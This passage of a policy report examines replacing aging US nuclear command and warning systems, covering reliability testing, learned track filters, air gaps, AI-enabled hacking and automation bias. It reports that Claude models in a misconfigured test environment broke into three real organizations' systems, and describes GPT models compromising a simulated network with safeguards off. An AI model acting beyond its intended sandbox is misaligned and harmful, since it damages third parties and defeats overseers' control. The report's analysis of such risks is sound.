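One was by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a requirement typical of aviation, that a system have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the mean time to failure must then be

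10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10 billion hours.

A tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure. Running ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years, but test costs rarely allowed more than ten copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

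Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini showed why with records from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken about 22 times that estimate. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that estimate. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also add a new fault, and only more running time will show whether it has.

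Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the one-in-a-billion aviation standard takes only 16 days. Testing the Space Force's false-track filter to that standard would require simulating nearly all the test tracks. At 6,500 tracks a month, the filter would handle about 90 in ten hours, so the test would take about 90 billion tracks. A few hundred computers could process that many in a year, but the satellites would need more than a million years to record them.

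Looking back on their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main limit was now often whether engineers could trust the simulation and the method for deciding which answers were right, rather than running time. This limit is serious for a warning model, since nobody can compare a simulated mass attack with a real one.

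How far this counts against machine learning depends on how reliable the component has to be. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit varies with the system and the available evidence, and they objected to readers who had taken a fixed number from their work. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from a British defense laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least one case, though probably not in all. A warning model might need far less reliability than the aviation standard requires. If a second sensor and a human crew would catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, the model could be 1,000 times less reliable than the whole system has to be. This is the best reply to the 1993 papers, but someone would have to show that the other safeguards are that good and that they don't fail in the same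 cases as the model.

The argument also applies to old code, so no amount of testing could show that SACCS meets the aviation standard either. But engineers can get other evidence about ordinary code by reading it and sometimes proving things about it. With a learned component, they have to rely on testing for almost everything, including the rare cases for which testing is weakest.

### How can engineers contain a learned component?

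The most promising approach is to put a simple program around the learned component and verify that program instead. The Department of the Air Force manual describes a small device like this for weapons. It only checks for a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and switches off all critical functions if the message stops. Engineers can check such a simple device very thoroughly, so they have less to prove about the large program beside it.

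Similarly, a protection system in a civilian nuclear plant monitors a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they pass fixed limits. Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* describes the company's project for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to show how engineers could build such a system with much more rigorous methods.

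In missile warning, a checker could, for example, make the crew's screen show every object that is climbing and accelerating like a missile and could reach North America, whatever score the learned filter gave it. For the AI message router that Major General Neuman proposed, a checker could send every launch order over the existing fixed routes as well as the ones the model chose. The model could then speed up delivery, but its mistakes could not stop an order that would otherwise have arrived.

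A checker can enforce only what its designers can state as a simple rule, and the model is needed because no simple rule separates missiles from forest fires. The checker therefore has to show many tracks that the model would have correctly hidden, which removes some of the model's benefit. Checkers also do little to prevent false alarms. They can reject an object that moves in a physically impossible way, but not a false track that looks like a missile. They are therefore better suited to learned filters, whose worst error is hiding something, than to learned detectors, which can report an attack that isn't happening.

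Running the model in parallel without authority is safer still. The model receives live data and engineers record its answers, but crews never see them. The manual already contains a suitable design, in which critical software may send status data over a one-way link to less strictly controlled software but must not accept anything back. Such a trial is probably the best source of realistic evidence before a model enters service. However, it is slow because real launches are rare, and it can't show how crews will behave once they start to rely on the model.

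Freezing the model means it stops learning once it enters service. This fits the existing rules, since the manual forbids software from modifying its own instructions and allows only certified versions into operation. There is little reason to accept anything else in a nuclear system. But a frozen model gradually becomes outdated as other countries build new missiles and the Space Force replaces its satellites. If certifying an update takes two years, crews may have to choose between an old model and none. A frozen model could eventually become a legacy system, especially if the developers don't keep the training data.

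Developers could combine all this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. This approach suits machine learning because developers can make the argument even if no one can understand the component by reading it. They might argue that the filter rarely hides a missile, that the checker catches the most dangerous errors, and that crews can switch the filter off. Reviewers can then challenge each claim.

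The weakness of a safety case is that people can write a convincing one for a system they already believe is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that a plane with 30 years of successful flights must be safe. A safety case for old nuclear equipment could easily repeat that mistake. Independent reviewers with the power to reject the case, like those who do cross-check analysis, would help.

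Mathematical proof gives the strongest evidence about learned components, but so far mainly about small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method called Reluplex and used it on networks for an experimental system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would never give certain wrong advice within a defined range of distances and speeds. Such a proof covers every input in the range, including ones no tester would have tried.

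The collision networks were easier to verify than most because engineers could describe a dangerous situation with a few numbers. Defining what every possible missile looks like to an infrared sensor is much harder. Without that definition, engineers can prove only narrower facts, such as that a small amount of sensor noise won't change the answer for a given track. The false-track filter is a better candidate for verification than most models because it uses dozens of features rather than whole images. A model with few inputs and few internal units might be a little less accurate, but that could be a good trade for nuclear warning if engineers can prove more about it.

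### Can AI help to verify the old code?

Engineers don't need to verify a machine learning model if they use it only to work on the old programs and keep it out of the live system, because they can check what it produces. They might use it to explain a routine, write tests for it, translate it into a newer language or look for a proof that the routine is correct. A translated program is readable source code, so analysts can trace, review and test it under the existing rules. A proof is even easier to check, since a small, trusted program can confirm each step regardless of how the model found it.

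Results from 2025 suggest that these tools are useful. In the August final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source programs for planted flaws. The systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, and also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 44 percent with Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, a general proof language. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate their current abilities.

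Neither result involved 1970s assembly code, however, and the proof tasks came with the specification already written. Old nuclear software often lacks one. A model can infer a specification from the code, but that specification will describe what the program does, including its mistakes. If the program wrongly discards long messages, the inferred specification may list that as a requirement, and the proof will then confirm that the program meets it. Deciding what the program should do still requires retired programmers, old manuals and the people who operate the system.

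Translated code can be tested against the original because the old machine still works. Engineers can feed the same recorded messages to both programs and investigate each difference, using the old program's output as a partial guide to the right answer. An AI tool can generate extra messages to test statements in the code that the recordings never reach. Comparing the two programs will not reveal faults they share, and it may miss timing problems unless engineers also reproduce the original devices and their delays.

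The rules would slow such a translation down. Developers need approval to change the language, and the new version needs a full independent check. In 2024 DARPA began a program to translate C into Rust automatically, because Rust prevents many common memory errors. But the Department of the Air Force manual accepts only Ada, C and C++ for new application code. The rewrite of the manual might reasonably add Rust. It should probably keep the independent check, since a 100,000-line program would still have about 100 faulty lines if 99.9 percent were translated correctly.

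AI tools could also weaken the independence on which cross-check analysis depends. Suppose the developer uses an AI model to translate a program, and the analysts use the same model to write their tests. If the model misinterprets an old instruction, it may make the same mistake in both the translation and the tests, and the faulty program will pass. The Air Force already requires the two organizations to obtain their tools separately, but two copies of one model have the same weaknesses. The Air Force could require different models from different companies, though those may have been trained on much of the same public code. Human analysts would still need to read the most critical routines.

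Even a flawless formal proof can rest on a wrong assumption about the hardware. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Such figures would be especially useful now, because AI can produce proofs much faster than people can check whether they prove the right thing.

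## Are old, isolated systems safer from intrusion, and what does keeping them cost?

Verification mostly looks for accidental errors, which intruders also look for and exploit. Many of the officers who run old nuclear equipment think its best defense is that outsiders can't reach it. They have a good case for an air gap, which means that a system has no network connections to the outside. They have a weaker case that age itself makes a system safer, because engineers can isolate a new computer too.

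### Why officers trust the old machines

The best-known version of the argument comes from Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missiles in 2014. In CBS News' *Who's minding the nukes?* (2014), a reporter asked him about the large floppy disks in a launch control center, and he answered that the older systems provided "huge safety" against cyber threats. He said engineers had analyzed the entire network a few years earlier, found it extremely secure, and advised the Air Force to leave it as it was, at least "for right now."

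General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, had told the Senate much the same in March 2013. He said that much of the command system was old and that some of it ran over dedicated point-to-point wires, which made an attack from outside very difficult. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the message system SACCS, said in 2019, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address."

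The argument that old, isolated systems are safer from intrusion has some merit. An intruder in another country needs a path to the target, and there may be no path to a computer wired only to a few others. Malicious software written for office computers won't run on a 1970s IBM machine. Few people touch the equipment, so security staff can vet each of them, and anyone who works on a nuclear missile must have a second person watching.

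Old programs are also small. Suppose one line of code in 10,000 contains a flaw an intruder could use. A program of 100,000 lines would have about ten such flaws, while a modern operating system of 50 million lines would have about 5,000. The rate is invented, but the difference in size is realistic.

A modern system also needs constant repair. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that rate, if a nuclear command computer used the kernel and independent engineers took six months to check each new version, the computer would always be about 6,000 fixes behind. Most of those fixes would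 concern features the computer never used, but someone would have to work out which ones it needed.

### Is the isolation real, and has anyone tested it?

A computer that was isolated when engineers installed it can end up connected ten years later through a series of small changes that each seemed reasonable. Barriers can also be easy to get around. In 2008, an infected flash drive led to a serious compromise of the Pentagon's classified networks.

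Even the missile fields may have been less isolated than Weinstein said. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 about a search for weaknesses that President Obama had ordered after a missile squadron lost contact with its weapons in 2010. Unnamed officials told Blair that investigators had found several problems, including one involving internet connections at the Minuteman silos. Blair described a risk that missiles might be out of service for days or weeks, not that someone could launch them. His account is hard to reconcile with Weinstein's statement that "we're not up on the Internet," unless the Air Force had removed the connections by 2014.

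People can rely on a system's isolation and be wrong about it, as a case from 2026 shows. The AI company Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack. Anthropic says the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models then broke into the real systems of three organizations. The company discovered this by reviewing transcripts of its tests. The mistake was in an environment that another company had supplied, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

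The Anthropic incidents did not involve a nuclear system, and the comparison with SACCS is imperfect. Modern equipment is often connected by default, so someone has to configure its isolation correctly, whereas someone would have to add a connection to a machine with a few dedicated wires. The incidents are therefore a stronger warning about replacement systems than about the old ones.

Even old, isolated systems need spare parts, repairs and sometimes new software, all of which come from outside and can give an intruder a way in. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), an 18-month study by outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes a case that involved no computer network. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence altered 16 IBM electric typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad so that they transmitted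 every keystroke. Although the typewriters were simple, familiar machines, the alterations went unnoticed for years, and the United States learned of them only because another country's intelligence service tipped it off.

A record without known intrusions is weaker evidence of security than a record without breakdowns is of reliability, because a competent spy tries to hide an intrusion.

The board found that the military regularly evaluated nuclear forces for reliability and readiness, but had not assessed most of the systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles. The later analysis that Weinstein cited may have covered more, but the Air Force has not published it, so outsiders can't tell what kind of attacker the engineers considered.

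It matters a great deal which kind they assumed. The board divided attackers into six tiers:

- Tiers I and II mainly use flaws that are already known.
- Tiers III and IV have the skill and money to discover new flaws.
- Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected.

Isolation and unusual hardware should stop nearly all attackers in the lower tiers. The typewriter operation belongs at the top, where the board placed only a few countries, including the United States, China and Russia. These countries are also the most likely to be interested in each other's nuclear forces.

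GAO found that officials in other weapon programs were too confident about their systems' security. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), it reported that from 2012 to 2017 Pentagon testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Program officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. When GAO followed up in 2021, testing had improved, but three of the five programs whose contracts it examined had awarded those contracts without any cybersecurity requirements.

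The GAO findings are a good reason not to accept "we believe it is secure" from anyone who hasn't tested the claim. But the weapons GAO examined were new and full of software and connections, so Weinstein could fairly have cited the findings as a reason to keep the old system he had.

Two studies help separate a system's age from the qualities that protect it. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018), by Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis of the London think tank Chatham House, points out that many nuclear systems predate today's advanced computing and that their designers gave little thought to cyber threats. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin put more weight on complexity. Every function that commanders ask for adds code and connections, which makes the system harder to defend, so he urged them to limit their requests. If Lin is right, SACCS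 benefits from doing one job with little code, and a new system limited to that job could share most of that benefit.

The Defense Science Board reached a similar position, valuing isolation highly but not treating age as a protection. It wanted the Pentagon to isolate old systems that nobody could keep up to date, because it considered them a danger to the rest of the network. It also wanted some of the most important conventional forces kept separate from the general ones, possibly including just 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds.

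### What have AI models changed about hacking?

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In earlier tests, the institute had planted a weak path for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

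| OpenAI model | Completed runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Models' ability to attack networks has improved quickly. In April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model became the first to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models could reliably compromise a well-defended one without human help.

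The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No defenders tried to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the testers had intended. Zero Energy also imitated an ordinary company's network, not a military one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a more modest result. The model made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and scored 52 percent in evasion, almost the same as the older model's 51 percent. A model that is good at breaking in but only fair at staying hidden is less useful against a network that people watch around the clock.

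These results make isolation more valuable for old nuclear systems and obscurity less valuable. Even a capable model can't attack a machine it has no way to reach. But rare hardware and forgotten programming languages protected a system partly because few people understood them. AI tools that could help Air Force engineers understand old assembly code could also help anyone else who obtained a copy of it.

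Horne sees a related danger in civilian technology, which comes less from new kinds of attack than from vulnerabilities that organizations have tolerated for too long and that AI can now find at scale. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. The warning is still a forecast, since Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks.

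AI has probably changed the board's middle tiers the most. Discovering new flaws took a well-funded team in 2013, but for some targets it may now take a few hundred dollars and a weekend. The top tier has changed less, because altering equipment before delivery or recruiting an insider still requires people in the right places.

The board also wrote that US deterrence would remain viable "only because" the most capable attackers were a few governments with much to lose. That reassurance weakens if more groups acquire similar skills. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra at those tasks by the summer of 2027.

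Defenders can use the same models, and for isolated systems they have an advantage. The Air Force could build a copy of an old system in a closed laboratory and have AI models attack it for months at very little cost, without connecting the real system to anything. That would largely answer the complaint that nobody has tested the old systems properly.

### What would a machine learning component bring across the gap?

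Machine learning does not require the internet. A small classifier that uses a few dozen features of each track could run on a computer in a locked room. The risk comes from what must be brought into that room to build the classifier and keep it useful.

Warning computers already receive sensor readings over dedicated links in fixed formats, so a filter that uses only those readings adds no new connection. A program that also takes in commercial imagery, video and intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants, would need a feed for each of them. Each feed is another link to secure, and it often connects to another organization.

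Data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples a model learns from, can do harm even if the corrupted data never touch the live system. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that it may be easier than researchers had believed. They studied language models trained on text from across the internet. The Space Force's false-track filter learned from the military's own logs, which would be much harder for outsiders to alter. The finding is more relevant to general AI products for planning or intelligence, whose buyers usually can't inspect the training data.

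Old software may go years without a change, but a learned model needs regular retraining. Suppose, for illustration, that each delivery of new software has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing something harmful. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one harmful delivery is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent, with yearly deliveries and 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21 percent, with monthly ones. Careful checking would lower the risk of each delivery, but frequent updates leave less time for it.

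Modern chips are also harder to inspect. Technicians can examine SACCS's circuit boards under a microscope, but not a modern processor with billions of transistors. The Defense Science Board warned that many systems use the same processors, typically made overseas in places the Pentagon can't trust. Any modern computer has these problems, whether or not it runs a machine learning model. Hays similarly argues that the overall change from analog to digital equipment introduces network and supply-chain risks that the old systems either didn't have or had in a different form. Machine learning adds to these risks if it needs specialized chips that only a few companies make.

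Machine learning also adds suppliers. Besides the company that writes the program, others may label the data, provide the software libraries or run the tests. With each of them, the Pentagon, like Anthropic, would have to trust or check isolation that somebody else had set up.

Offline tools can weaken isolation too. The Air Force wants an AI agent for Minuteman maintenance that would bring together records now scattered across separate systems. The scattering has a small security benefit, because a spy who gets into one system sees only a fraction of the records. A single interface to all of them would be a much better target. The agent couldn't launch a missile, but the board considered stolen design information among the most damaging losses the Pentagon had suffered. The benefits for maintenance probably justify the tool, provided the Air Force protects the combined records more strictly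 than it protected the separate ones.

### Would a frozen model on an isolated computer be a good compromise?

Engineers could install a frozen model on a computer whose only outside connection is a one-way link that brings in sensor data. Crews would see the model's output on their screens. This setup would preserve most of what Weinstein valued.

The model would still need occasional updates. To retrain it, developers need records of the live system's inputs, so data must leave the room and a new model must later be brought in. A yearly update, carried in by hand after an independent check, would keep these transfers few enough to supervise, but the filter may not recognize a new missile for a year or more. Crews could manage this if the filter only marked tracks as doubtful and they could switch it off. Yearly updates would be a bad arrangement for a filter that hid tracks completely.

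The hardware would age as well. Commercial AI chips go out of production within a few years, while nuclear equipment stays in service for decades. A system built around one of those chips could have SACCS's spare-parts problem by 2040. A small model that runs on an ordinary processor would avoid most of this problem, and the Air Force could buy a lifetime's supply of spares at the start.

The compromise suits narrow jobs, such as filtering tracks, but works much less well for broad ones, because software that combines many changing sources can't be both isolated and up to date. An agency that says a tool must have live access to a dozen outside feeds has given up isolation, and should have to justify the tool as a connected system.

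### What does it cost to leave the old systems alone?

In October 2010, a missile squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming stopped receiving electronic messages from all 50 of its missiles for a little under an hour. Those were about one in nine of the country's land-based missiles. Weinstein later called the interruption serious but not dangerous, because of the safety features built into the weapons.

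Blair wrote that a badly installed circuit card in an underground computer caused the outage; hackers were not involved. He also wrote that during the outage the crews could not have launched the missiles on the President's order or seen whether somebody else was trying to launch them. An administration official said at the time that the President's ability to use the force had not decreased, presumably because aircraft can also send these missiles a launch command.

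The outage mainly threatened the "always" half of the always/never requirement. But officials in Washington did not know at first that a circuit card had failed, and they had to consider whether it was an attack. Unal and Lewis worried about this kind of doubt. Officials had time to find the fault on a quiet day in 2010, but during a crisis with Russia, the sudden loss of 50 missiles might have looked like the start of a war. Old equipment can therefore contribute to inadvertent escalation by breaking down, and isolation does not prevent this. A worn part can also produce a false warning, as the failed chip did in 1980.

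CBS News found many other signs of wear in 2014. Crews said they often couldn't hear each other on their telephones. Water had seeped into a silo. The blast door protecting the way to one launch center had been broken for years and was propped open with a crowbar. Colonel Carl Jones said manufacturers no longer made many of the parts, so the Air Force had to work out how to make each one and then test it.

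That year the Air Force promised $19 million to improve launch centers and silos, according to CBS News' *Inside America's missile fields*. Spread over 45 launch centers and about 450 silos, that is less than $40,000 a site.

Scarce parts can eventually weaken security too. When the original manufacturer stops making a component, buyers have to look for leftover stock or a new supplier. The Defense Science Board reported that counterfeit parts from commercial supply chains were already widespread in Pentagon systems. Each repair may therefore make an old system less trustworthy, even if nobody connects it to a network.

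The replacement for the Minuteman III missile is late, and the wait is likely to be long. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970, and the Air Force planned to retire the force in 2036. Because of the delay, GAO has examined whether the missiles could stay in service until 2050, when the oldest would be almost 80 years old. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* summarizes GAO's answer as feasible, but with significant risks to upkeep. GAO's 2025 review of the program mentions aging ground electronics and a limited supply of parts for test launches. Fewer tests would mean less evidence that the remaining missiles work.

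### Keep, replace, or replace with machine learning?

The three options differ most in the kinds of failure they make likely.

| | Keep the old system | Replace it without machine learning | Replace it with machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion from outside | Hard while the isolation lasts | Hard if designers keep it isolated and simple | Harder to prevent, with more data, updates and suppliers |
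| Independent checking | Slow, with lost documents and few experts | Easiest, if the requirements are clear | Partial, since nobody can read the learned rules |
| Breakdowns | Increasingly likely | Likely at first, then less so | The same, plus gradual loss of accuracy |
| False tracks | Operators dismiss them by hand | Some improvement from better processing | Probably the largest reduction |
| Main cost | Parts and skills that run out | Money and years of delay | The same, plus data, retraining and repeated testing |

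Outside experts disagree about how ambitious a replacement should be. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts, concludes that modernization should emphasize innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems with newer versions. It makes a good argument that the surroundings have changed even where the equipment hasn't. For example, phones and commercial data now make it much easier to identify the people who work with nuclear weapons, so limiting access to a few people offers less protection than it did.

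But Shaw and colleagues also describe AI tools as unreliable and vulnerable to attack, and they want Congress to bring more commercial companies into the work, which would mean more suppliers and probably more connections. James Miller, a former Pentagon official, gave the Senate more cautious advice from a later Defense Science Board study that he co-chaired. Its recommendations, Federal News Network reports, included that new nuclear weapon systems not be "networked by default." According to Inside Defense, another of the board's studies included "deep concerns" about the systems the President uses to command in a national crisis and a call to make them more resilient.

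The best choice probably differs from one part of NC3 to another. SACCS carries short messages over fixed routes, which conventional software does well. Machine learning would add risk for little benefit, so a simple, isolated replacement is better than either keeping the old system or adding machine learning. A learned filter could be worth adding to warning sensors, because crews have to deal with thousands of false tracks and the satellites are replaced every decade or two anyway. The United States seems to have made that choice already, if SciTec's description of its software is accurate.

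In both cases, the Pentagon would do better to replace the computer first and add a learned component afterward. Engineers could then run the old and new systems side by side and compare them with only one thing changed. If the learned component later proved unreliable or unsafe, crews could switch it off and still have a modern computer. They lose this option if the program makes the new computer and the learned component depend on each other, and any delay in the model then keeps the old machine in service longer.

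## Will the people in the chain catch the machine's mistakes?

Crews can switch off a faulty component only if somebody notices the fault. Proposals for machine learning in missile warning usually rely on people to notice faults, and the standard example is a Soviet officer who noticed one. His case shows that human review can work, but a display that a model had already filtered and scored might lack several of the clues he used.

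### September 26, 1983

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command center south of Moscow that received data from new Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and his screen reported a missile launch from a base in the United States. The computer gave the report its highest reliability rating. Within minutes it reported four more launches. Relations with Washington were very poor because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people aboard.

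Petrov decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. His account of why comes mainly from interviews he gave much later, to the *Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013, so hindsight may have made his reasons neater. He expected an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He was an engineer who knew the system well, including that it had been rushed into service. The alarm had passed nearly 30 automatic checks faster than he thought possible. Specialists watching the satellites' pictures saw no rocket trail, although his instructions were to rely on the computer.

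He was far from certain, and later put the odds at about even. Ground radars could not detect any missiles until they rose above the horizon. He knew he had been right only when the radars found nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's false alarm.

By Petrov's own account, the computer had already sent the alert to the General Staff, and he telephoned to report it as false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes instead that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. Other officers would still have had to believe the warning before anyone launched, so Petrov may not have prevented a war alone. But he caught the machine's error and reported it, which is what human review is supposed to achieve.

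| Petrov's clue | Would it survive if a model had filtered and scored the data? |
|---|---|
| Only five missiles | Partly. A filter that hid most of a real attack could also leave five |
| A new, hurried system | Only if crews know the weaknesses of the current version of the model |
| Checks passed too quickly | Probably not. A model normally gives its score almost at once |
| No rocket trail in the pictures | Only if someone still watches the pictures |
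| Nothing on radar, minutes later | Only if the radar data stay separate from the satellite data |

The missile count is the most worrying of these. Petrov could treat a small number as a sign of error because nothing between the sensors and his screen was designed to remove doubtful tracks. If a filter removed such tracks, an officer who reasoned as he did might dismiss a real attack.

A model that had been right for years would also have earned more trust than the Soviet satellites had, so the officer on duty would have less reason than Petrov did to doubt its one serious mistake. Petrov also thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack, and human judgment is a weak safeguard if it depends on who is working that night.

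### How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a model's false report of an attack. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, as could happen if a filter hid a real missile.

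The best-known military cases involve Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a series of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made the initial error and the Army's habit of relying on the automatic settings made it worse.

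According to the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, Patriot's software labeled the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification equipment did not respond to Patriot's signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and believed they were the target. The U.S. Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed its label as the jet's path changed.

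Patriot did not use machine learning, but a learned classifier could make the same kind of mistake by putting a plausible but wrong label on a real object. Missile warning crews have some advantages over the Patriot crew, since they control no weapons, usually have several minutes, and can call other command posts. But the Patriot crew's trust in the system came largely from their training, and a warning organization could train its crews the same way.

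Experiments give a better idea of how often people make such mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

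Participants changed their answers after the AI's advice about 23 percent of the time. The rate was about 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those with moderate knowledge, and 16 percent among those with the most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, and a short training course could do the same. But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

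*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a follow-up to the earlier survey, distinguishes good changes of answer from bad ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from that survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

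Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rate estimated from the study's statistical model was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets still did much better, perhaps because of their training, though the study can't prove that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably far too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include rounds in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change. Still, people do sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members reported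 that it was descending toward them.

For several reasons, warning crews could do worse than the cadets:

- The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while a warning model would almost always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate.
- Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A warning display might show the model's score first.
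- The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger with a filter.

But warning crews are also more experienced than cadets, work in teams and know that their decisions matter. The cadets were doing a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit.

Studies of experts suggest that experience helps less than one might hope. In a flight simulator study that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine, and all of them shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that weren't there.

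Doctors have the same difficulty with newer systems. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with training in AI, diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

People's skills can also fade when they rely on a machine. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland compared doctors' performance without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may explain part of the drop. If the same thing happens to warning crews, then when they have to switch the model off, they may perform worse than they did before it was introduced.

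### Would a second person help?

Nuclear procedures often require two people, mainly so that nobody can act alone. But two people who see the same score on the same screen don't judge it independently. If two cadets did judge independently, and each followed wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, both would follow it only 0.7 percent of the time.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. The participants were students, so the result may not hold for a professional warning crew, but it is still a good reason not to count a second crew member as a second safeguard.

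A second person helps more if they have different information. In 1979 and 1980, officers at other command posts caught the false alarms because they could see data directly from the sensors. To preserve that protection, one crew member could work from the sensor data without seeing the model's scores, then compare conclusions with a crew member who had seen them before either reported. This would take more staff and a little more time.

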